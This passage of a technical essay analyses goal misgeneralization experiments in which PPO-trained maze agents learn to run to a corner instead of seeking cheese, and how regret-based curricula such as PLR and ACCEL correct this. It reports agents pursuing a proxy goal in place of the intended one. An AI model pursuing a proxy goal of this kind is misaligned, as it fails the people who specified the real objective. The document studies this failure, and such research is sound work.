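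Noise is a manageable problem for this method. Around 18 percent of the mazes with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable, so returns vary a lot from maze to maze. The average over 256 mazes has a standard error of about 0.024, more than three times the loss in the worked example. Subtracting the oracle return maze by maze removes the noise from unsolvable mazes. Even then, if the agent loses 0.7 in one maze out of a hundred, measuring its average loss with a standard error of a tenth of that average would take about 10,000 random mazes. But simulating mazes takes little compute, and an experimenter can also test the distinguishing mazes separately.

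The more serious difficulty is that very different mistakes can produce the same gap. A gap of 0.007 might mean seven wasted steps in every maze or complete failure in a few rare ones. Wasted steps appear in every PPO batch but each changes the return only slightly, while missing the cheese changes the return a lot but happens in few mazes per batch. Training may correct one of these mistakes and not the other, so the gap of a mouse trained with α at zero may be a poor guide to how much proxy-seeking the same training would leave uncorrected.

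Another approach is to repeat the training with different random seeds, which change the network's starting values and the levels it meets, and see how much the final returns differ. If runs that differ only in their seed routinely finish 0.05 apart, it seems unreasonable to expect any one of them to be within 0.007 of the maximum. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that such differences are often large and that the usual ways of stating uncertainty risk understating them. One reason is that researchers often report uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as they add runs even if the runs vary just as much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight mice for each setting in the corner mazes and shaded one standard error around the mean in their plots. With eight runs, one standard error is a little over a third of the standard deviation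 between runs.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured variation between seeds in offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data to reach specified goals. The average variance of the success rate was between 0.0025 and 0.0043 in the four environments, which the paper calls small. The standard deviations are therefore about 0.05 to 0.07, or seven to nine times the loss in the worked example. These figures don't transfer directly to PPO agents in mazes. Tanaka and Mahmood also found that adding normalization layers to the network narrowed the variation in PPO, so the spread depends on details of the network as well as on the task.

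A small spread between runs is also compatible with a large ε, because spread measures how far the returns are from each other rather than from the maximum. Eight mice that all run to the corner would have nearly identical returns, all equally far below the maximum.

The results above suggest that no single value of ε holds for PPO in general. With a nominal 1 percent of distinguishing mazes, always waiting in the corner lowers average return by at most about 0.009, and the mice still learned to go there. In CoinRun, with 2 percent of coins moved, ignoring the coin lowers it by at most about 0.008, and PPO mostly corrected this behavior. One threshold could explain both outcomes only if it fell close to these two nearly equal losses. The threshold more plausibly varies with the game, the network and the amount of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect longer training to lower it.

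A fair test would estimate ε from training runs without distinguishing levels, use it to predict the share of distinguishing levels at which the agent should stop pursuing the proxy, and only then vary that share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share from 0.001 percent to 10 percent without making such a prediction, so the share at which the mice begin to seek the cheese can't by itself confirm that a tolerated loss was the cause.

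## Cheese in the Corner: how rare is too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner, their 13-by-13 maze. The mice kept running to the corner until the share reached about 10 percent. In CoinRun, 2 percent was mostly enough.

### The set-up

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same set-up for two other games, Cheese on a Dish and Keys and Chests. Each game has one program that generates levels where pursuing the proxy loses the agent little or no reward, and a second that generates levels where it usually loses some. Training draws each level from the second program with probability α and otherwise from the first. The values of α ran from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. Two baselines set α to 0, where nothing in training discourages the proxy, and to 100 percent, where nearly every level does. The 100 percent baseline shows how well the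 same network can do with the same amount of training.

In Cheese in the Corner, the first program puts the cheese in the corner before it places the walls, so the corner is always open. The second program places the walls first and then puts the cheese and the mouse on two random open squares. The corner is therefore a wall in about a quarter of the second program's mazes.

The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Each is 15 by 15 to leave room for a border. The input therefore always includes the cheese's position. But in the ordinary mazes the cheese is always in the top left, so its grid never changes and a network can do perfectly well without using it.

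After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested all eight mice at each value of α on 256 mazes from the second program, for 512 steps in each maze. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so even a mouse that never finds the cheese gets four attempts at each maze.

The highest possible average return in these tests is around 0.92, because about 7 percent of the mazes are unsolvable and discounting reduces the return a little further. A mouse that ignored the cheese and headed for the corner would still score above zero, because it would sometimes run into the cheese on the way. The corner is 12 steps away on average from a random square of an open grid, and a typical maze has about 126 open squares besides the mouse's own, so this mouse would collect the cheese in roughly one maze in ten. In CoinRun, by comparison, the crude policy of Armstrong and colleagues collected the coin in more than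 half of the levels.

### Failure until about one maze in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that the mice's return in distinguishing levels falls when those levels make up less than about 10 percent of training. They tested no share between 10 and 100 percent, so the sweep shows roughly where the mice start to seek the cheese but not how much they would gain from a higher share.

The shape of the curve can't separate a tolerated loss from a weak learning signal, even though a threshold seems to support the tolerated-loss account. The shares in the sweep span four powers of ten, and on that scale gradual improvement would look much like a threshold. If return rose linearly with the share, from 0.1 with no distinguishing levels to 0.92 at 10 percent, it would be about 0.18 at a share of 1 percent and 0.11 at 0.1 percent. The mice would seem to fail at every share until the last tenfold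 step, even though each additional distinguishing level had helped equally.

When disambiguating episodes make up 10 percent of training, always waiting in the corner lowers average return by up to about 0.09. That is more than ten times the loss that PPO mostly corrected in CoinRun. If both results depend on how large a loss training leaves uncorrected, that limit must have been much higher in the maze than in CoinRun.

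Langosco and colleagues also trained for 200 million steps, but they used quite different PPO settings as well as different games.

| | CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Bonus for random moves | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | 5 |
| Training levels | 100,000, used repeatedly | New ones for each batch |

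The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network, and the bonus for random moves (the entropy coefficient) keeps a policy from settling too early on one move in each situation. Both were ten times smaller for the mice. The bonuses are not strictly comparable, because Langosco and colleagues also rescaled the rewards, but each difference would plausibly make a mouse slower to drop a habit. Part of the gap between 2 and 10 percent may therefore come from these settings rather than from the difference between mazes and platforms.

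Testing this would take little computing time. One domain randomization run in this maze takes about 40 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor, so training eight mice at one new setting would take a little over five hours. *jaxgmg*, a public code library for studying goal misgeneralization, includes Cheese in the Corner and a PPO implementation for it, and most settings can be changed from the command line. It can also generate mazes without loops, like those of Langosco and colleagues, so an experimenter could vary the layout separately.

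### Checking that the mice were still competent

Mice that rarely encountered displaced cheese in training still scored well on the proxy reward, so bad navigation doesn't explain their low return in the test mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found high return in ordinary mazes at every value of α.

A "high" average reward is lower here than in a game the mouse can always win, because walls cut the mouse off from the corner in about 18 percent of ordinary mazes. The best possible average in ordinary mazes is therefore a little over 0.8. The maximum average proxy reward is even lower in the distinguishing mazes, because the corner is open in only about three quarters of them. If the mouse can reach an open corner about 82 percent of the time, as in ordinary mazes, no policy can average much more than 0.6.

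As α rose, proxy return fell and true return increased. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the episode ends when the mouse gets the cheese, so a mouse that goes straight there cannot enter the corner afterwards. The fall in proxy return at high α therefore adds little evidence. The high proxy return at low α is much more informative because it shows that moving the cheese did not disrupt the mouse's ability to navigate the maze.

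### Maps of success and failure

An average return of 0.5 in the test mazes could mean that the mouse gets the cheese half the time wherever the cheese is, or that it always gets the cheese on some squares and never on others. To find out which, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one maze and one starting square, and placed the cheese on each of the 122 other open squares in turn. For each cheese position, they ran the mouse for 512 steps and coloured the square by the average return.

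The maps show that success depends on the cheese's position. As α rises, the mouse succeeds on a larger part of the maze, so the change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking does not happen all at once. Some maps also contain cheese positions where the mouse still fails, which the researchers call "blind spots". This fits the network Mini and colleagues studied, in which the cheese's position influenced whether the mouse went after it.

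A blind spot of one square barely lowers average return. Averaged over the random walls, randomly placed cheese is equally likely to be on any of the 169 squares. If 10 percent of training mazes have randomly placed cheese, it lands on a given square in about one training maze in 1,690. A mouse that always failed there would lose at most 0.0006 of average return. It would still encounter such mazes about 925 times during training, each time with different walls and usually a different starting square. The blind spot could survive because the loss is so small or because there are too few examples to learn from.

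The maps cover only one layout and only the first of the eight mice at each setting, so they are better evidence that blind spots exist than of where they usually lie. Success on a square also doesn't necessarily mean that the mouse was seeking the cheese, since the cheese may lie on the way to the corner. The map of the mouse trained with α at zero is the natural comparison, because that mouse's successes must be mostly accidental.

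### Counting the exceptions

From the total of about 1.56 million training mazes, we can estimate how many distinguishing levels each mouse met. The counts below are our calculations from the training settings, not figures that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report. The counts assume that each maze stays the same for a full 128 steps, and would be higher if the mouse got a new maze after every success.

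| Share α | Distinguishing levels in all of training | Average per batch of 256 | Times the cheese is on one particular square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 1% | 15,600 | 2.6 | 92 |
| 10% | 156,000 | 26 | 925 |

At the lowest share, the number of distinguishing levels a mouse meets varies noticeably by chance. With an average of 16, one mouse might meet 10 and another 22.

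Rarity alone can explain the failure at 0.001 percent. A distinguishing level appears only about once in 390 rounds of PPO, and most squares never hold displaced cheese. Rarity is a much weaker explanation at 1 percent, where nearly every batch contains a distinguishing level and displaced cheese appears in each square dozens of times. The network also doesn't have to learn about each square from scratch, because its convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in the maze. If the learning signal is still too weak at 1 percent, the reason must be partly that the agent learns little from each distinguishing level.

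### What one exception teaches

To judge a move, PPO adds up the errors in the critic's estimates from that move onwards:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

Here $\hat V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the remaining return at step t, and $r_t$ is the reward for the move. The error $\delta_t$ is negative when a move turns out worse than the critic estimated. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so an error counts about 5 percent less for each step between it and the move PPO is evaluating.

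A mouse that has learned to run to the corner starts 15 steps away from it, in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. In ordinary mazes, running to the corner always earns the reward, so the critic's estimates along the way are close to 1. What happens next depends on the critic's estimate for a mouse in an empty corner.

If the estimate for the empty corner is near 0, there is an error of about −1 when the mouse arrives. The mouse's first move, 14 steps earlier, receives about 48 percent of this error, so PPO makes that move clearly less probable. But if the estimate is still near 1, there is almost no error on arrival. The error comes only when the episode times out at step 128, and the first move receives about 0.1 percent of it. PPO then mainly discourages whatever the mouse was doing in the corner during its last few dozen steps.

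An experiment in CoinRun suggests a critic may well start out in the second condition. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. When they calculated which pixels influenced the estimates most, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. However, this agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so the result doesn't show how rare exceptions would change what a critic learns.

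Distinguishing mazes should correct the critic's estimate for the empty corner fairly quickly. Each failure in one supplies up to a hundred or so steps in which the mouse sits in the corner and the return is zero. Ordinary mazes supply no conflicting data, because their episodes end as soon as the mouse enters the corner.

But further improvement in the critic can weaken the penalty for running to the corner. If the critic also learns to give a low estimate from the start of an episode whenever the cheese is away from the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner and gets nothing does as well as the critic estimated. The errors are then close to zero, so PPO barely reduces the probability of the run. The penalty is therefore temporary, and it can disappear while the mouse is still running to the corner.

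Even while the penalty lasts, the update can also affect behavior in ordinary mazes. A maze with the cheese in the corner and the same maze with the cheese elsewhere differ in only two of the network's 675 input values. If the network makes little use of those two values, discouraging the run in one maze also discourages it in the other, where it was correct. When disambiguating mazes make up 1 percent of training, the next batch consists almost entirely of ordinary mazes and will reinforce the run again.

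The mouse has to reach displaced cheese by accident before it can learn the way there. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, the reward strengthens the route the mouse already prefers. The accidents that help happen when the mouse leaves that route, which it does less often as its policy becomes more settled.

Clipping also limits what PPO can learn from one such accident. With a clip range of 0.1, PPO's objective doesn't reward raising a move's probability by more than a tenth of its current value on a single batch. If the mouse takes the correct turning 1 percent of the time, one lucky batch would raise this to about 1.1 percent, and sixteen in a row would raise it to about 4.6 percent. This isn't a strict limit, since updates for other situations can also change the probability, but 16 distinguishing levels could achieve little even if the mouse found the cheese in all of them.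 When only 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, clipping matters much less than how often the mouse finds the cheese by accident.

Elliott and colleagues later trained mice in a version of this maze without inner walls. They used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, in a form without a critic. It multiplies each adjustment by the reward that followed, so mice learn only from episodes with a reward. In one run where the cheese was in a random place in about two thirds of episodes, the mouse still progressed from heading up and left to going directly to the cheese. Learning from successes alone can therefore be enough when exceptions are common and the maze is open, which makes it easier to find the cheese by accident.

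This suggests that the value of an exception depends on when it comes. Early in training, the mouse moves almost at random and can stumble on cheese in many places. Once it has settled on the corner, the same maze may produce only another failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew exceptions at the same rate throughout training. Moving them all to the beginning, without changing their total number, would test whether the mouse fails at 1 percent because exceptions come too late for it to find the cheese by luck. The test would need a control, because a long final stage with only ordinary mazes could also let the mouse drift back to the corner.

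### Exceptions that stay near the corner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried making the distinguishing levels less varied. The second program placed the cheese only within a square region at the top left of the maze. A region one square wide reproduces the ordinary mazes, and a region 13 squares wide covers the whole maze. The tests still placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization led to low return at every region size.

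Langosco and colleagues' earlier experiment also varied the cheese's position within a region around its usual corner, but it did so in every training maze, and the agents did better as the region grew. The later variant varied the position in only a share α of the mazes and put the cheese exactly in the corner in the rest.

In both experiments, a small region hardly penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner and taking any cheese nearby. This rule fails more often as the region widens, but the mice in the variant still did badly. The most likely reason is that the share of exceptions was already too low for even unrestricted exceptions to work. If so, widening the region could not have made the mice succeed. Repeating the variant with a 10 percent share, where unrestricted exceptions do work, would show how much the position of the exceptions matters by itself.

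## Replaying the levels where the agent loses most

A designer who knew that the mice were running to the corner could generate more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Regret-based training raises the share of such mazes without the designer needing to know this. While the agent trains, a second procedure, called the adversary, picks levels with high estimated regret. Researchers call this kind of training unsupervised environment design.

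Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice this way and kept the reward, the network and the number of steps used for PPO updates the same as under domain randomization, so the comparison tests what causes the failure. The supply of new mazes is also the same, with displaced cheese just as rare, but the mice spend more of their training on the mazes where the cheese is displaced.

### Minimizing the worst regret

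Instead of average return over a fixed distribution of levels, minimax expected regret judges a policy by its average regret under whichever distribution makes that regret largest. If $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy π over a distribution Λ, the acceptable policies for an optimization threshold ε are

$$\Pi_\varepsilon^{\text{MMER}}=\Big\{\pi:\;\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

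Here Λ ranges over every distribution on the level space, so α does not matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that every policy in this set has an average return at deployment within ε of the best possible.

The proof is short. As in the proof of Theorem 1, some policy is optimal in all levels. That policy has zero regret under every distribution, so the minimum on the right-hand side is zero. Any policy in the set therefore has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the one at deployment. Average regret is the best average return minus the policy's own, which gives

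$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})-\varepsilon.$$

The converse also holds: a policy that is within ε of the best under every possible distribution must belong to the set.

With α and ε both at 0.01, expected-return training permits complete failure in the distinguishing levels, whereas minimax expected regret allows an average loss of only 0.01 in them. But a limit of 0.01 is much stricter when it applies to the worst case. A mouse that misses reachable cheese in a single maze but is perfect in all others has a maximum regret of at least 0.88, so by this measure it is hardly better than a mouse that always waits in the corner. Some of the trained mice had blind spots, so they far exceeded this limit even where their average return was good.

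The theorem also assumes a perfect adversary. If the regret on the adversary's chosen levels falls short of the maximum by up to η, the bound loosens to ε + η. An adversary that never comes across displaced cheese can fall short by almost 1, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Replay and editing

Real adversaries have to search for high-regret levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two search methods, both of which keep a buffer of 4,096 levels.

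Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between two kinds of cycle:

1. In a screening cycle, the program draws 256 new mazes from the training distribution, has the mouse play them and estimates its regret in each. PPO does not learn from this play. The mazes with the highest estimates go into the buffer and displace those with the lowest.
2. In a replay cycle, the program draws mazes from the buffer, has the mouse play them, updates the policy with PPO and refreshes the regret estimates.

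On average, two screening cycles accompany each replay cycle. Replay favours mazes near the top of the regret ranking. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the rule for ranked replay as

$$P(\theta_i)\propto\left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}(\theta_i)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where β is a temperature. At the temperature of 0.1 used for the mice, the second-ranked maze has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. A smaller term favours mazes that have gone a long time without replay, since their estimates may be out of date.

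The other method, ACCEL, adds an editing step. After each replay cycle, the program makes 12 small random changes to every maze it has just used, has the mouse play the edited mazes, and screens them for inclusion in the buffer. In the main experiments, a change could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but could not move the cheese. Edited copies of a maze with displaced cheese therefore also have displaced cheese, so one rare maze can produce many more of the same kind.

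Screening makes the mouse play about three times as many steps under both methods as under domain randomization, and a run takes about 80 minutes instead of 40. PPO still learns from only 200 million steps and maximizes average return, now over the replayed mazes.

### Estimating the loss

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best return achievable in each level, which is usually unknown. The more realistic estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried substitutes the best return seen so far:

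$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\hat V_{\max}(\theta)$ is the highest return the agent has ever obtained in the level and $\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$ is the current policy's average return there. The "oracle" version replaces the first term with the exact best return.

If a mouse runs to the corner while the cheese lies 20 steps from its starting square, the exact estimate is 0.98 from the start. The best-so-far estimate is zero until the mouse reaches the cheese by luck, because both terms are zero. If it takes 40 steps to get there, the estimate jumps to about 0.96 and stays near that value as long as the mouse keeps running to the corner.

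Before this accident, the best-so-far estimate is the same for the maze as for one where walls cut off the cheese. The exact estimate differs, because an unsolvable maze has a best possible return of zero and so no regret. In practice, both methods quickly cleared unsolvable mazes from their buffers.

### Results in the cheese mazes

In both cheese mazes, the adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than ordinary sampling would have, whichever search method and estimator it used. In Cheese in the Corner, this prevented the failure at a 1 percent share of distinguishing levels with every combination of search method and estimator, whereas domain randomization needed about 10 percent.

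When α was below 1 percent, the result depended on the adversary's design. The amplified share fell as α fell, and under the weaker versions the mice eventually went back to the corner. PLR with the best-so-far estimate was the least robust version overall. ACCEL with exact regret was robust at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese, domain randomization avoided the failure when 1 percent of training levels were disambiguating. Regret-based training also avoided it at lower shares where domain randomization failed. Marking the dish in more input channels made domain randomization much more prone to failure, but barely changed the regret-based methods' performance or the amount of amplification. A more salient proxy therefore seems to increase the amount of contrary training a mouse needs, but the mouse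 can still learn the intended goal.

The number of exceptions each search method encounters helps explain why the methods differ. We estimated the counts below from the batch sizes and the ratio of screening to replay, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not report them.

| Share α | New distinguishing mazes that PLR screens | New distinguishing mazes that ACCEL screens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,000 | 16,000 |
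| 0.1% | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 310 | 160 |
| 0.001% | 31 | 16 |

PLR can replay exceptions often, but it can't create more of them. When exceptions make up 1 percent of levels, PLR finds enough to fill its buffer after about an eighth of training. At 0.01 percent, all the exceptions it finds during training would fill less than a tenth of the buffer.

ACCEL finds only half as many new exceptions but can make more by editing the ones it finds. If 0.001 percent of mazes have displaced cheese, it would screen about 16 of them in an entire run. The edits don't move the cheese, so the mouse would train with cheese in about 16 squares besides the corner, yet in the tests it did well with cheese placed anywhere. A mouse trained with domain randomization at the same percentage also met about 16 such mazes, mostly once each, but learned to run to the corner.

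This comparison rules out one version of the weak-signal account, because the few exceptions were varied enough for the network to learn to seek cheese across the maze, at least once edits had changed the walls and starting squares around them. Under domain randomization, the mice had too little training on mazes like these.

The regret-based methods also amplified the exceptions when these were confined to a region around the corner, a variant in which domain randomization had failed. In some cases they prevented the failure, even though the tests placed cheese all over the maze. This supports the suspicion that rarity was the main obstacle in that variant.

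### Edits that may move the cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also compared four versions of ACCEL that differ in how edits can change the cheese's position. In the table, "redraw" means placing the cheese at random with probability α and in the corner otherwise, as in ordinary sampling.

| Version | Effect of the edits on the cheese | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (the main version) | Leave it in place | Highest of the three versions that depend on α |
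| Binomial | Leave it in place in about 35% of edited mazes, redraw it in the rest | Between the identity and constant versions |
| Constant | Always redraw it | Lowest of the three |
| Unrestricted | Move it to a random square | Succeeds even when α is 0 |

In the constant version, editing a maze with displaced cheese nearly always puts the cheese back in the corner, which removes what made the maze useful. At a share of 1 percent, this happens in 99 of 100 edited copies. The binomial version keeps the cheese displaced in some copies, and the identity version keeps it displaced in all of them. Robustness rose in the same order, which is good evidence that the mice improved because they trained on more mazes with displaced cheese, not because of some other effect of editing.

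The edits help explain the success at α = 0. The random generator never placed the cheese outside the corner in those runs, but the unrestricted edits moved it out almost every time, and ACCEL screens one batch of edited mazes for each batch of new ones. The adversary therefore had many mazes with displaced cheese to choose from. This did not require identifying the corner as a proxy, but it did require someone to write an edit that could move the cheese.

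### Why training on the lowest returns failed

A simpler adversary would choose the levels where the agent earns least, without estimating the best possible return. A mouse that waits in the corner earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, so this adversary should also find the distinguishing mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it with PLR and two versions of ACCEL, and the mice did badly whether the cheese was in the corner or elsewhere.

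The adversary had filled around 80 percent of its buffer with unsolvable mazes at most values of α, whereas about 18 percent of the generator's ordinary mazes are unsolvable. When all new mazes came from the random-placement generator, where only about 7 percent are unsolvable, the unsolvable share of the buffer still fell only to around 50 percent.

This failure comes from the objective, which is to maximize return in the worst level. If the level space contains one unsolvable maze, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so all policies tie, including one that never moves. Using regret instead avoids this because every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze.

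Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that training failed mainly because the mice never received any reward in the chosen mazes. The exact-regret adversary also favours mazes where the mouse currently earns nothing, but only if it could earn something there. The mouse can still learn from these mazes because it may earn a reward by chance.

### More signal and a higher cost

These experiments show that training on more distinguishing levels fixes the failure, but not why the original share was too small. Suppose replay raises the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 percent to 10 percent. A batch then contains about 26 of them instead of 2.6, so PPO has ten times as many chances to learn from displaced cheese. Always waiting in the corner also lowers average return over the training mazes by up to 0.09 instead of 0.009. Replay should therefore help whether the original problem was a weak signal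 or a tolerated loss.

Besides changing the share, replay removes unsolvable mazes, repeats some mazes many times and adapts to what the mouse has learned. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the resulting feedback, in which the curriculum determines the agent's experience and the agent's behaviour determines the next curriculum. Any of these changes could cause a difference between replay and domain randomization. The domain randomization runs with a 10 percent share help isolate the effect of the share, because they changed nothing else and also prevented the failure in Cheese in the Corner.

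Longer training separates the two accounts somewhat better because it adds signal without changing how much the agent loses per level by pursuing the proxy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice for longer in Cheese on a Dish, the results improved only slightly. This is slight evidence against the weak-signal account, but the extra training increased the number of exceptions the mice saw by a much smaller factor than replay can.

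A more direct test would use replay until the mouse reliably goes to the cheese, then switch to ordinary sampling at 1 percent. If the mouse kept going to the cheese, that would favour the weak-signal account, because the small loss from going to the corner would be enough to maintain the intended goal and the difficulty would lie in learning it. If the mouse drifted back to the corner, a loss of 0.009 would be too small to maintain the goal, as the tolerated-loss account suggests, though something else, such as proxy salience, would still have to explain why the mouse drifted towards the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not run this test.

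### Better estimates of regret

The gap between the two estimators shows how much an adversary's performance depends on an accurate value for the best possible return. In a third game, Keys and Chests, errors in the best-so-far estimate made ACCEL perform worse than domain randomization. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025 thesis work on open-ended training) also treats misestimated regret as a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

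Common estimators can also go wrong because they rely on the critic. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two of them in a robot navigation game where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The scores tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than how much it could still improve, so training kept returning to levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that poor value estimates from the critic caused this. Exact regret worked well in settings where they could calculate it. The best-so-far estimate used for the mice doesn't rely on the critic, because it takes the current return from actual play, but it still needs one success.

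Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A maze where the mouse finds cheese placed away from the corner 1 percent of the time scores only 0.0099, the same as a maze it solves 99 percent of the time, even though the mouse's regret in the 1 percent maze is close to 1. Scoring by learnability would therefore be slow to pick out the mazes that the mouse almost always fails once it has learned to run to the corner.

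Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, instead estimate regret by how far the agent's later reward falls short of the highest value the critic predicted during the episode. A mouse that runs towards an empty corner while the critic still predicts reward there would produce a high score. An older estimator, positive value loss, counts only the moments when the agent does better than the critic predicted, so it would largely miss this run. But the new score also depends on the critic's error, so it would shrink once the critic had learned that the empty corner is worthless.

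Mead and colleagues tested the estimator in mazes where a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent must first fetch a key. These mazes resemble distinguishing levels because ignoring the key works in nearly all the others, but an agent that fails in them lacks a skill rather than having the wrong goal. PLR did extremely poorly with the older estimators and much better with the new one. In larger mazes, replay fell well behind a learned generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, because random sampling seldom produced a maze that required the key. That generator relies on the agent not seeing the whole maze, so it would need changes to work for the cheese mice.

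The new estimator still scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, to keep out unsolvable levels. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which applies regret to training language models on reasoning problems, makes the same choice. Neither method would therefore prioritize a maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese. One could train a separate agent on each level to find that level's best return, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation when each level takes many steps to learn.

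Yuan and colleagues score a level by how much a trial update on it changes the policy's parameters, rather than by regret. Their method outperformed established regret-based methods in standard mazes, though they did not test for proxy goals. Such scores could help to separate the effect of a stronger training signal from the effect of losing more reward by pursuing the proxy. An experimenter could keep the share of distinguishing mazes at 1 percent and use the score only to choose which ones to include. If the mice then learned to seek the cheese, a stronger signal would have been enough, because going to the corner would lose them no more reward on average than before.

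### What the method takes for granted

Regret-based training amplifies whatever the reward favours in rare levels, so the reward must be correct there. If a faulty reward favoured the corner whenever the cheese was elsewhere, a mouse that went to the cheese would have high regret, and the adversary would train it to go to the corner instead. Rare situations are also where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the reward being correct in rare levels, and reply that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes a similar assumption. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in these levels, but they don't offer such a method.

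The adversary must also be able to reach distinguishing levels, because it can't replay a situation that neither the generator nor the edits produce. It doesn't need a list of these levels or a description of the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of the world can supply a very wide range of situations. For cases where every available level fits both goals, they point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help when its situation is unfamiliar.

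Partial observability weakens the guarantee of Theorem 2, which relies on one policy being optimal in all levels. That may be impossible if the agent can't tell some levels apart. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the reward is 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The best the agent can do is guess, which earns zero on average and leaves a regret of 1 in each maze, however long it trains.

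A regret-maximizing adversary nevertheless keeps choosing these two mazes. If the agent must also learn ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal, its regret there can never exceed 0.9, so the adversary has no reason to choose them, even if the agent fails every one. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. If the cheese mazes were added to this training, a mouse that always waited in the corner could still be a minimax-regret policy, because its regret would never exceed 1.

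Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding a term to the bound. The term is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, minus the regret unavoidable at deployment. When the level space includes the T-shaped mazes but deployment has only cheese mazes, the term is 1 and the bound is useless.

Beukman and colleagues propose training the agent in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy and records which levels the adversary chose. The next round removes those levels from the adversary's choices, fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them, and minimizes the worst regret over the remaining levels. This repeats until no levels remain. They prove that a new round never increases regret in the levels already removed, or the worst regret among the others. In the example, the second round would train the agent on the ordinary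 mazes, where it can still improve. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, outperformed standard regret-based training in settings with high unavoidable regret, although running it until the adversary has chosen every level is infeasible.

The mouse sees the whole maze, so unavoidable regret can't explain why the weaker adversaries failed at very low shares. They either found too few mazes with displaced cheese or failed to detect the mouse's losses in them.

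## Keys and Chests: a proxy that costs little

In the cheese mazes, a mouse that runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere usually gets nothing. In Keys and Chests, the third game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, pursuing the proxy often loses the mouse only time. The mouse opens chests with keys and earns a reward only for opening a chest. Collecting every key is close to the best strategy when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, the mouse wastes steps on keys it can't use.

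### Keys as a stand-in for chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea to Matthew Barnett, who in 2019 suggested moving an agent from mazes where keys are scarce to mazes where they are not. Langosco and colleagues built the first version by adapting the maze game Heist. The agent picks up a key by walking over it, and opening a chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio. No training level had plentiful keys, so this experiment is a baseline for the later one.

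In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the picture. Langosco and colleagues describe what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

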